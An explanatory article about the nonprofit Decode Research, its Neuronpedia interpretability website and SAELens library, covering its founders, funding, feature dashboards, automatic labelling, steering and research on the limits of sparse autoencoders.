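# Decode Research and Neuronpedia: the organisation, its people and its open interpretability tools

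## What is Decode Research, who started it and who pays for it?

Decode Research is a small nonprofit project that makes free software for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its two main products are Neuronpedia, a public website for looking inside AI models, and SAELens, a software library for training sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that researchers use to break down the internal activity of a larger one. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built Neuronpedia in 2023 and still runs it. Joseph Bloom, who wrote SAELens, and Curt Tigges worked with Lin at Decode and have since moved to other employers.

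### What the tools look at

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has long been a standard model for interpretability research. It has 12 layers and keeps a running list of 768 numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to.

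Any information about the text that the model uses must be somewhere in its activations, but it is hard to find. An obvious place to start is the single neuron, one unit in a layer, whose activation is one number. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. This is apparently because networks represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, so each concept is spread across many neurons, which it shares with other concepts.

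A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo the packing. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* (2024), a reference entry that Bloom last edited, defines it as a technique for splitting activations into a sum of interpretable components. The SAE is trained to rebuild the activations for one token by adding together a few directions from a large learned set. A direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers, which can be present more or less strongly. Training favours both an accurate copy and using as few directions as possible at once, and these two goals conflict.

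Each learned direction is a feature, and ideally each feature stands for one concept. In GPT-2 Small, for example, Bloom found a feature that makes the first names of presidents more likely as the next word, and another that is active on short stretches of text that express thanks or apology. But nothing in the training rewards features that people can understand, so somebody has to check whether each one makes sense.

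Researchers check a feature by running a large amount of text through the model, collecting the passages on which the feature is most active and reading them. Neuronpedia collects these passages in advance and gives each feature its own web page, called a feature dashboard. Without a shared site, every group would have to repeat the computation, and researchers couldn't send a colleague a link to an odd feature. In early 2024, Lin also argued in a funding application on Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to support, that the data were growing so quickly that researchers without good infrastructure or engineers would find it increasingly hard to contribute.

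### From a game to a research tool

According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), Lin set up Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons, rather than for SAEs. He combined Neuroscope, an earlier catalogue of neurons by the researcher Neel Nanda, with data and code from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had asked GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what each neuron responds to.

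GPT-4's explanations were often poor, and Lin thought that people could do better if the work was fun, so he built a game. Players looked at the texts that most activated a neuron and typed in an explanation, and OpenAI's scoring program measured how well it predicted the neuron's activations. In a second mode, "Dig", players checked explanations and earned bones, a currency they could spend on hats for their characters and pets. Lin hoped to use the answers to train a model that could explain neurons accurately by itself. The game collected over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

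Players beat GPT-4 on this test, but it is unclear how much better their explanations were, because the result depends on a scoring program that Lin himself criticised when he released the game. If a neuron is active on "cat" only after a colour, as in "blue cat" or "white cat", the right explanation mentions the colour, but the program often gave a higher score to "the word 'cat'".

Some people also doubted the project's purpose. Austin Chen of Manifund, who gave the project its first $2,500, praised the website but had little sense of whether it would help technical AI safety. Another commenter on the Manifund page asked why the network could not generate the explanations itself. Lin replied that machine explanations were not good enough yet, and that data on how people arrive at good ones would be useful in any case. He also accepted that single neurons might be the wrong thing to explain.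 By the public release, the game included about 3,000 usable features from SAEs that Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aidan Ewart had trained. In 2025, Lin judged that the game had helped with only one part of one research question.

Joseph Bloom's work led to the change of direction. Early in 2024 Bloom was in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, working under Nanda and Arthur Conmy. He published a set of 12 SAEs for GPT-2 Small, one for the residual stream as it enters each of the model's 12 layers. Lin generated dashboards for the first 3,000 or so features of each layer, put them on Neuronpedia and told Bloom afterwards. By February, dashboards for all the features were up. Each SAE has 24,576 features, 32 for every number in the residual stream, so the full set has 294,912, which Lin rounded to about 295,000 dashboards in a progress update.

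Bloom's SAEs were quick to train, because advice from Anthropic and others had cut the training time for an SAE of roughly this size to about three hours. They also looked accurate. When Bloom replaced the model's real activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, the model's prediction error rose only from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57. On average, between 12 and 71 features were active per token, depending on the layer.

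A second researcher then tried to reproduce these figures and got errors as high as 6.45. After a public discussion, Riggs found the reason. Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, and the copies became much worse on longer passages. Within 128 tokens the two sets of figures agreed. It was useful to learn this early, because anybody using the SAEs on ordinary long documents would otherwise have had trouble without knowing why. The discovery depended on Bloom having released the SAEs for others to test.

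In March 2024 Lin and Bloom announced that Neuronpedia would drop the game and serve researchers who work with SAEs. They said that modern biology depends on large shared databases of genes and proteins, and suggested that neural network researchers might need something similar. Bloom had studied computational biology and worked as a data scientist with academic and drug-company laboratories. He and Lin did not claim to know which tools researchers would want, so they planned to build quickly, listen to complaints and discard what nobody used.

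They also did not promise that SAEs would work. They called themselves cautiously optimistic and said that if the method was bad, a shared platform should help people find that out sooner. When one reader raised the serious concern that an SAE might pick up patterns in its training text and reveal little about how the model itself computes, Bloom had no settled answer.

Lin and Bloom also stated that Neuronpedia was not an AI safety organisation. For the moment they were testing the narrower idea that such a tool could speed up valuable research. But Bloom's later profile describes Decode as an organisation for AI safety research infrastructure, and by March 2025 Lin was arguing that if understanding models better raised the chance of a good outcome from advanced AI by even 0.01%, the expected number of lives saved would be very large.

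### When Neuronpedia became Decode Research

In March 2024, Lin and Bloom called the whole project Neuronpedia. The earliest dated use of the name Decode Research appears to be in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), which covers a grant round in the second half of that year. The organisation therefore probably formed between the spring and autumn of 2024, around the Neuronpedia website, which was already about a year old.

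It is less clear who counts as a founder. Bloom writes that he cofounded the organisation, which implies at least one other founder. Lin is the most likely candidate, since he had created its main product, Neuronpedia, but sources usually describe him as Neuronpedia's creator and primary contributor rather than as a Decode founder. A grant application to Manifund lists Tigges with Bloom and Lin as Decode team members but does not identify the founders.

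MATS's profile of Joseph Bloom lists him in the programme's fifth cohort, which ran over the winter of 2023–24, but it also says that an unnamed fellow from the summer 2024 cohort cofounded Decode Research. The paragraph about the summer cohort also appears in MATS's profile of Michael Pearce, another former fellow, so it is stock text and may well refer to somebody other than Bloom. The public record does not show whether MATS means a second cofounder or has assigned Bloom to the wrong cohort.

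Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), last updated on 13 January 2025, describes Decode Research as the builder and operator of the site and Ashgro Inc. as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives money and handles legal matters for a project it hosts. Donations also go through Ashgro. The fundraising page, *Decode*, covers both Neuronpedia and SAELens, gives San Francisco as the location and lists Ashgro as the host. According to the terms, Neuronpedia has no advertising and no plans to make money, so it depends on grants.

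### Who has paid for it

The known funding runs as follows. Where the table gives no amount, the funder's or recipient's account of the grant does not include one.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Manifund, from Austin Chen's budget | $2,500 | Retroactive payment for the working demo |
| 2023 | "EV", probably Effective Ventures | $25,000 | Early work on Neuronpedia, apparently for three months |
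| 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | Not given | One year of Neuronpedia |
| Second half of 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Jaan Tallinn's money | $133,000 recommended | General support of Decode Research |
| After Gemma Scope's release in mid-2024 | Neel Nanda, through Manifund | Not given | Computing dashboards and labels |
| By March 2025 | AISTOF (AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund) | Not given | Support for Neuronpedia |
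| By October 2026 | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Anthropic | Not given | Support for Neuronpedia |

The first two grants, of $2,500 and $25,000, were small. Chen thought that hiring an engineer of Lin's quality for the three or four weeks the demo took would have cost $10,000 to $20,000, so the $2,500 paid for a fraction of the work Lin had already done. The only source for the $25,000 is a Manifund comment thread in which someone congratulated Lin on a grant from "EV" and Lin subtracted $25,000 from his request. Lin later described a three-month grant from an effective altruism fund, which is most likely the same money.

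By 9 February 2024 all of it was gone and Lin was paying the bills himself. He was also doing all the programming, design and support, working more than 70 hours a week. He asked for $250,000 to cover a year: about $90,000 for taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, $3,000 a month for contractors, and the remaining $5,000 to $7,000 a month to live on. He called this close to the minimum. He explained that GPT-2 Small can more or less run on ordinary processors, but larger models need expensive graphics chips. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from advanced AI and other catastrophes, then paid for a year, so Lin could work on the site full time while Bloom helped with its direction.

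The Survival and Flourishing Fund confirms the $133,000 figure for 2024. A panel estimates how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and a simulation turns the estimates into recommended amounts. Decode was recommended $86,000 by the recommenders on the main track and $47,000 by a simulated recommender that averages the views of the whole panel. The total includes a $20,000 speculation grant, an advance that the fund awards before a round ends. These figures are recommendations, and the fund warns that some may fall through, but Lin thanked the fund in March 2025, which suggests that the money arrived. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) has no entry for Decode, which may only mean that Decode did not apply.

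The dashboard grant had a narrower purpose. Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a very large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Decode planned to make 40 million dashboards for it, each with an automatic label, which is more than 130 times as many as Bloom's SAEs had needed. In its application on Manifund, the team reported that a fifth of the dashboards were finished and promised to spend the whole grant on computing. Nanda, who had suggested that they apply, expected to fund at least part of the grant. The parties had agreed the amount beforehand.

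Open Philanthropy and Anthropic are probably more recent supporters. Lin's March 2025 acknowledgements don't include them, but Neuronpedia's home page lists both as supporters as of October 2026. Unusually for a supporter, Anthropic also publishes some of its interpretability research through the site.

The published amounts add up to $160,500 over about a year and a half, well short of the $250,000 that Lin wanted for a single year. The undisclosed grants must have made up a good part of Decode's funding, so nobody outside can say how large its budget is or how long its money will last. EA Funds reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, an early source of Decode's money, is closing down. A new Transformative AI Fund, starting with about $1 million, is open to applications.

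### Who runs it now

Of the two known departures that can be roughly dated, Bloom's came first. By April 2025 he was leading the White Box Evaluations Team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, so he spent at most a year at Decode after it took that name. He is now the institute's Head of Model Transparency, and his team studies whether people can monitor and audit AI systems and detect scheming.

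Tigges, who was Decode's science lead, has moved to Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. He was still at Decode when it applied for the Gemma Scope funding.

SAELens's original author no longer works on it, and David Chanin is now its active developer. It is the only public repository in Decode Research's account on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Chanin also trains SAEs for new models, and Neuronpedia hosts his sets for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, among others. This work still uses Decode's name. Neuronpedia's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows an update to Decode Research's Qwen 3.5 SAEs from about May 2026.

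Neuronpedia is still Lin's project. In early 2025 he put most new features on hold for two months to prepare the code for public release, partly because the old way of working did not scale. Neuronpedia's own engineers had to build most of each feature that research groups requested, then check with the researchers that it was right. Opening the code meant that outsiders could in principle write the technical parts themselves, though Lin expected to keep doing most of the work in the near term. He was still adding to the site in August 2026, when Neuronpedia introduced interp-engine, a program for running interpretability methods quickly. The home page names only him under "Who We Are" and now lists Decode Research as a supporter, but the terms of use still call Decode the site's builder and operator.

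## How does Neuronpedia work?

Most of Neuronpedia consists of feature dashboards, which the team computes in advance. Other parts of the site run a model on demand, so people can test a feature on their own text or use it to change what the model writes.

### From raw text to a web page

Feature 26 in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small is a fairly ordinary example. It belongs to one of the 12 SAEs that Bloom published in early 2024. Neuronpedia lists it under "5-res-jb", which stands for layer 5, residual stream, Joseph Bloom. Layer numbering starts at zero, so this SAE reads the residual stream as it enters the sixth of the model's 12 layers.

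To make the dashboard, a program first runs GPT-2 Small over a large sample of text. For feature 26, Neuronpedia used about 3.1 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each. At each token, the program multiplies each of the 768 numbers in the residual stream by a weight that the SAE has learned for feature 26, then adds up the results and a constant. If the total is negative, the program sets it to zero. The result is the feature's activation on that token, and it is zero for most tokens.

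Feature 26 has a density of 0.694%, so it is active on about one token in 144. If that rate holds for the whole sample, it is active on around 22,000 tokens, too many to read. The program therefore keeps the passages with the strongest activations, which appear on the page.

The program next works out which output words the feature favours. A language model chooses its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The score depends on how well the final residual stream matches the model's learned vector for that token. The program takes the dot product of each token's vector with the feature's direction, as if the feature fed straight into the output. The dashboard lists the ten tokens with the highest results and the ten with the lowest.

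The highest-scoring tokens for feature 26 are "Hector" (0.71), a pair of brackets and "Mehran", which have little obvious in common. Another feature in the same SAE, which responds to the word "concept", has a much clearer list. Neuronpedia gives its top two tokens as "ually" (1.65) and "ual" (1.15), which complete "conceptually" and "conceptual". The calculation leaves out the seven layers that the residual stream still has to pass through. Those layers may use a feature in ways the calculation misses, so the lists of output words range from very informative to close to noise.

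Finally, a program sends the strongest examples to a language model, which generates a label. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated "mentions of blog posts" for feature 26, and GPT-4o mini generated "references to blog posts and related content". The page then goes online with its own link. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that visitors can vote on labels, add their own, leave comments and collect features in lists.

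The agreement between the two labels is limited evidence that they are right, because both models were given only the top few of perhaps 22,000 examples. The strongest examples can share something that the weaker ones lack. Feature 26 responds to one token in 144, which is a lot for blog posts, even in web text, so it may well respond to things that neither label mentions. The sample may also contain no text that would expose a wrong label.

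To test a feature's label, visitors can type new text into a box on its dashboard and see how active the feature is on each token. For feature 26, they could try "I wrote a blog post", "I wrote a newspaper article" and "I painted the fence post". If the feature is active on the blog post and the article, the label is too narrow. If it is active on the blog post and the fence post, it probably tracks the word "post" and has little to do with blogs. Without the site, this check would take some programming and copies of the model and the SAE.

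### Writing and scoring the labels

Nobody could label tens of millions of features by hand, so Neuronpedia relies on auto-interp, in which a language model writes the labels. The method began with OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which covered all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 was given passages with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote an explanation. Then, given only the explanation and some text, GPT-4 predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The explanation scored higher, up to 1, the more closely these predictions matched the real activations, because a good explanation should let someone who has never seen the neuron predict when it is active.

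Only about 1,000 neurons, roughly 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. A low score can mean either that the explanation is bad or that the neuron has no simple explanation. Even a high score doesn't measure how the neuron affects the output. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron active on full stops, which could be making a capital letter more likely or counting sentences.

Both labels for feature 26 come from a version of OpenAI's method that Lin adapted for newer models. Labels from this version can vary greatly with the model that writes them. On Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page, which lists recent examples, GPT-4o mini labelled one feature in Google's Gemma 2B as being about economic agreements or negotiations, while GPT-4o labelled it "names of places or locations". The sample passage beside both labels is a citation of the journal *Science of the Total Environment*,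 but neither label mentions journals.

Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, introduced a replacement for the old labelling method in June 2025. He thought the old method produced wordy labels and ignored useful evidence. It did not show the labelling model the feature's top output words, and it concentrated on the token where the feature was most active, although some features mainly predict the next token. The new method gives the labelling model the top ten output words and a list of the tokens that follow each activation peak, and prompts it for a very short answer. For one Gemma 2 feature, the old method produced the label "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the labelling model. The token after each peak was always "8", and the new method produced "say 8". For another feature, the old label mixed locations, political words and code, and the new one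 was "cities".

Lin accepted that such short labels might miss subtle patterns in longer texts, though he had not yet found a case. He supported the change with examples but gave no scores, so it is hard to tell how often the new labels are better. The labels still vary with the model that writes them. Neuronpedia's page for the new method, *np_max-act-logits*, shows a feature that Gemini 2.0 Flash labels "con" and GPT-4.1 nano labels "science/tech".

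By November 2025, Neuronpedia had adopted another labelling method, the "General Explainer", designed for models that reason before they answer. Its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced new labels made with this method for many Gemma Scope features. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* describes the method as giving the labelling model fewer instructions and relying more on its intelligence. Neuronpedia shows that one feature, which GPT-4o mini had labelled "references to hooks or hooking mechanisms in various contexts", now also has the label "hook and fasteners".

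Automatic labelling doesn't always work. The label for one feature in Llama 3.3 70B includes a long stretch of the labelling model's reasoning about whether to use "internal monologue" or "internal thoughts", and Neuronpedia published all of it. General methods also do badly on unusual models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that existing methods gave unhelpful labels like "snippets of code" for an OpenAI model trained only on Python code. Neuronpedia wrote a method for that model, which gave labels like "for loop and its iterable".

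Scoring has changed too. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* describes a method from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, that asks a model a yes-or-no question instead of having it predict exact activations. The model sees the label and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The test uses 100 passages on which the feature is active, ten from each of ten bands of activation strength, and 100 on which it is inactive and random tokens are marked. The score is the average of the two success rates. If the model is right about 90 of the active passages and 70 of the inactive ones, the label scores 0.8. Guessing gives about 0.5. Because the active passages come from all ten bands, a label that fits only the strongest examples scores lower.

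Newer methods are also much cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Researchers can also judge a label by what happens when they change the feature's strength. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, 2025) found that this approach can explain features that other scores miss. But only some of Neuronpedia's labels have a score, so it seems best to treat a label as a guess until someone has tested it.

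### Searching and steering

The quickest way to find a feature is to search the labels for a word or idea. This fails if the label is wrong, so the site can also run text through the model and list the features most active on it. Neuronpedia demonstrates this on Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs with a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. If the user selects only the tokens of the book's title, the top result is a feature that is active on "Great". The user can also limit the results to certain layers.

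In April 2025, Neuronpedia added a search that lists the strongest features for each token separately (Lin, 2025, *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*). It can hide features that are active on almost everything, which otherwise crowd out the interesting ones. The search covers only one SAE at a time, so users cannot use it to follow a concept through all the layers of a model.

Search and dashboards show when a feature is active. To see what it does, the user can steer the model with it. By default, according to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the site multiplies the feature's vector by a chosen strength and adds the result to the model's activations as it writes:

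new activations = old activations + strength × vector

Users can steer the model towards a feature with a positive strength or away from it with a negative one. Neuronpedia shows the normal and steered replies side by side. Users can also upload their own vectors. Neuronpedia's example uses a "dinosaurs" vector for Gemma 2 2B with a prompt to write a one-sentence story.

There are two alternatives to simple addition. The first takes only the part of the activations that lies along the vector and multiplies it by the strength. Setting the strength to zero removes that direction exactly, whereas adding a negative amount of the vector may remove too little or too much. The second limits how far the activations can go along the vector, and doesn't change activations below the limit.

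### The data and the code

Since March 2024, Neuronpedia has had an API, which lets other software request data or run experiments. Neuronpedia describes it as the world's first interpretability API. It covers all the site's functions. Usage is limited, for example to 240 steering requests an hour, but Lin offered researchers higher limits for free. By June 2025, the API's record was 100,000 calls in a day.

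Lin found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to respond to words starting with "z". He used the API to test it on 427 such words from a Scrabble list, and it was active on all of them. This is good evidence that the feature rarely misses a z-word, but measuring how often it is also active on other words would need a second list.

Downloading the data in bulk is easier for larger jobs. Neuronpedia's early guide, *API and Exports*, listed full exports for some SAEs and offered others on request, usually within 48 hours. By November 2025, Neuronpedia said exports of all its data were public.

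The largest change came on 31 March 2025, when Lin released the site's code and more than 4 terabytes of data. *Decode* lists both under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. Anyone can now run a private or public copy of Neuronpedia with their own model and SAEs, and get the same dashboards, search, steering and API. A group can therefore study unpublished SAEs without putting them on the public site. Users can also connect one part of Neuronpedia, such as the web pages, to a different system for running models. A local copy starts with an empty database, so users have to import the data they want.

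Lin's main reason for the release was that the team's engineering time limited how many collaborations it could take on. For AxBench, a Stanford steering benchmark, the team had to build a way to search "concepts", an alternative to SAE features. Three weeks after the release, Lin called the setup process "crap" and said that better documentation and tests were a priority. By June he was thanking three outside contributors for small improvements and apologising for a backlog of unreviewed contributions.

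### How large the site is

Neuronpedia's published figures count different things at different dates.

| Date | Figures |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 11 models; over 60 million features and similar items; over 50 million explanations; over 3 billion activations; over 4 terabytes |
| October 2026 | 40 models listed; 50 million features or vectors to search; over 5 terabytes |
| November 2026 | 8.6 million neurons in 10 models; over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models |

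The November figures come from Neuronpedia's *Introduction*. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The figure for them has not changed since Neuronpedia announced it on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in June 2026.

In October 2026, the home page lists 50 million features, fewer than the 60 million Lin reported 19 months earlier, even though the site had added many models in between. Most likely, nobody has updated the home page. It may instead count only features with labels, which would match the March 2025 figure of 50 million explanations. Either way, 60 million is probably the safer minimum.

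### Running the models

Live tests, text searches and steering all need a model running on Neuronpedia's servers. Lin released interp-engine, the program that now does this work, on 31 August 2026 (Lin 2026, *Introducing*).

Interpretability software reads a model through hook points. candle-mi, another interpretability library, defines these as named locations in a model's computation where a program can read or change activations. Feature 26, for example, uses the hook point for the residual stream as it enters layer 5. Developers name and arrange the parts of their models differently, so code for one model may fail on another or read a slightly different quantity without any error. interp-engine has 34 standard hook points that work the same way on models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so researchers can repeat an experiment on a second model and know they are measuring the same quantity.

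interp-engine is also meant to be fast. Software that serves models at high speed usually gives little access to their internals. According to Lin, vLLM, a widely used example, gives access only to the residual stream. interp-engine normally runs on vLLM and adds access to the other points in the model.

Lin reports two speed comparisons between interp-engine and Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for running models, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. interp-engine had more than 40 times the throughput. It also ran the Jacobian lens, a method for reading concepts from activations, about 7 times faster with the same outputs. The first figure is probably higher because throughput counts many requests at once. Transformers is a general-purpose library that people choose more for convenience than for speed, so we cannot infer from these figures how interp-engine compares with other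 fast systems.

To check accuracy, Lin compared the engine's outputs on more than 50 models with those of Transformers and other interpretability engines. He says this uncovered errors in some of the other engines, which he helped to fix. The test scripts are public, so others can repeat the comparison. He expects the extra speed to let Neuronpedia's visitors use larger models and longer texts, with higher usage limits.

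### A map of the field

In April 2026 Neuronpedia also opened the Interpretability Explorer, a map of tools, papers and attempts to replicate them, grouped by topic. Lin and colleagues argued that AI models had made interpretability tools cheap to build, often for a few dollars and a good prompt, but that the results were hard to find. Anyone can add an entry under a topic, and editors help fill in the map. The Explorer is still labelled "Beta".

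## What does SAELens do, and how useful have sparse autoencoders proved?

Most of Neuronpedia's dashboards describe the features of an SAE, which someone has to train first. SAELens is Decode's software for training SAEs. Its documentation, Decode Research's *SAELens*, lists Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin as its authors.

### An SAE in formulas

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a token's activations into a list of feature activations, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximate copy of the original. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write them like this:

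encoder: f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

decoder: â = W_dec f + b_dec

- a is the token's activations, a list of D numbers.
- f is the list of feature activations, one for each of the SAE's L features. L is usually much larger than D.
- W_enc holds the encoder's weights, with one row for each feature, and b_enc holds one constant for each feature.
- σ is a function that switches weak features off. In the simplest SAE it replaces negative numbers with zero.
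- W_dec holds the features' directions, one column for each, and b_dec is a constant list of D numbers.
- â is the copy.

Training adjusts the weights and constants to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activations and the copy. S is the sparsity penalty, which in a standard SAE is the sum of the feature activations, and λ is its weight. Some SAEs have a third term, which discourages features that are never active.

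In a small example, a model has only two activations, a = (3, 1), and an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, b_dec is zero, each constant in b_enc is −1, and λ is 2. The encoder computes 3 − 1 = 2, 1 − 1 = 0 and −3 − 1 = −4, then replaces the negative number with zero, so f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0). The error is 1² + 1² = 2 and the penalty is 2 × 2 = 4, so the loss is 6. Without the constants, f would be (3, 1, 0) and the copy would be perfect, but the penalty would raise the loss to 2 × 4 = 8. Because training reduces the loss, it favours the sparser, less accurate version.

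In this example the best value for the constants is −λ/2, which gives the following results.

| λ | Feature activations | Active features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |

As the penalty grows, the weaker feature drops out first, because using it reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty. The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that remain active. At λ = 2, the stronger feature's activation has fallen from 3 to 2, which makes the copy worse without increasing sparsity. Several newer kinds of SAE avoid this shrinkage.

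### What SAELens adds

SAELens can load a published sparse autoencoder (SAE), such as one from Gemma Scope, if the user gives the names of the collection and the SAE. The same command works for any SAE on Hugging Face trained with SAELens. Users can write a small loader for SAEs from other libraries, and the project encourages them to contribute it.

Users can also attach an SAE to a running model. SAELens works most closely with TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing a model's activations, and includes a class for running a model with SAEs in place. With other software, the user collects the activations and passes them to the SAE. For example, a 128-token passage in Gemma 2 2B gives 128 lists of 2,304 numbers, and the SAE returns the feature activations for each token. Bloom's accuracy check on his GPT-2 SAEs is one use of an attached SAE.

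A user training a new SAE picks an architecture and follows the run on live charts. Version 6 of SAELens changed training and loading, and Decode published a guide for moving older code to it. SynthSAEBench, an extension of SAELens, covers most of the architectures in current use.

| Architecture | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the sum of the feature activations, as in the example |
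| JumpReLU | Gives each feature a threshold; the feature is off below it and keeps its full strength above it |
| TopK | Has no penalty and keeps only the k most active features for each token |
| BatchTopK | Applies the limit to a batch of tokens together, so some tokens can use more features than others |
| Matryoshka | Makes nested groups of features each reconstruct the activations alone, which pushes general concepts into the smallest group |
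| Matching pursuit | Picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next |

In the example above, TopK with k = 1 would keep the first feature at 3. The error would be 1, half that of the standard SAE with one active feature.

### Do SAEs find a model's real features?

When Lin and Bloom relaunched Neuronpedia for SAE research in 2024, they said the work should help people find out quickly if SAEs were a bad method. Some of the strongest evidence of SAEs' faults has since come from Decode's people.

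*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which Bloom and Tigges wrote with Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and others, examines whether an SAE can give the one complete list of a model's basic features. It was presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. The researchers moved features from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some of them improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. The researchers then trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first and found that many of those features broke up further. A feature for "Einstein", for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A small SAE therefore leaves concepts out and a large one merges concepts that could stand alone, so there is probably no correct size.

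Chanin, Bloom and colleagues described a different fault, feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but training penalises the SAE for each active feature. The SAE can avoid one penalty by building the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off, which lowers the loss without making the copy worse. Anyone reading the general feature's dashboard would conclude that it detects words starting with S, and would not see that it misses some of them. Lin's Scrabble test of a "z" feature could have exposed such a gap, though it found none. The researchers checked hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing the size or the sparsity would not solve the problem.

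Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers cannot check an SAE against them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore created SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 invented features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. The program makes each artificial activation by choosing which features are active (34 on average), giving each a strength and adding them up. Some 10,880 of the features belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as an animal can be a golden retriever only if it is a dog.

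They trained five kinds of SAE, with 4,096 features each, on 200 million of these activations, and matched every SAE feature to the true feature it most resembled. They scored each match with F1, which reaches 1 only if the SAE feature is active exactly when the true one is. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, at about 0.88. When the SAEs were allowed more active features per token, they missed less but had more false positives. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.974.

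The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on labels, while SAEs are not. The SAEs were also too small to cover all 16,384 features, but this alone does not explain the shortfall, since an SAE that tracked 4,096 of them perfectly would score 1. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an SAE that is too small to represent every feature can reduce its reconstruction error by blending several true features into one. Every concept in SynthSAEBench is a direction by design, and the SAEs still get them partly wrong. This weakens a common defence of SAEs, that they fail on language models because the models may not store concepts as directions.

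### Does a better score mean a better SAE?

Matching pursuit reconstructed its inputs best of the five architectures in SynthSAEBench, but its features matched the true ones poorly. When the researchers packed the same true features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its features got worse, apparently because it relied on accidental overlaps between directions.

SAEBench had already found a similar mismatch in real language models. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues, including Lin, Tigges, Bloom and Chanin, presented it at the ICML conference in 2025. They released more than 200 SAEs and ran eight kinds of test on them. Better reconstruction did not reliably predict better results on the practical tests. Matryoshka SAEs produced slightly worse reconstructions than competing designs but were clearly better at separating concepts.

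This would be a good reason to judge SAEs by practical tests, provided that the tests work. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them and advised researchers to stop using two:

- **Spurious correlation removal.** A classifier learns from biased examples, such as texts in which every doctor is a man. The test measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the features most associated with gender. On artificial data, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones.
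- **Targeted probe perturbation.** The researcher switches off the features that matter most to one classifier, for example one that recognises a profession, and checks that the classifiers for other professions still work. When the researcher switched off 50 features or more, scores fell as training went on, for every SAE in the audit, as if training made an SAE worse.

The most reliable test was a form of sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can recognise something, such as the language of a text, from only a few SAE features. This version uses 113 datasets, up from five in the original. Its scores varied by about 0.2% when Chanin repeated it on the same SAE, compared with 23% for one setting of targeted probe perturbation.

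Even good tests were poor at detecting small differences. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. Researchers usually improve SAEs through small changes like these, so some published improvements may be due to chance. The audit used one language model for most of its work, but nothing suggests that small differences would be much easier to detect in other models.

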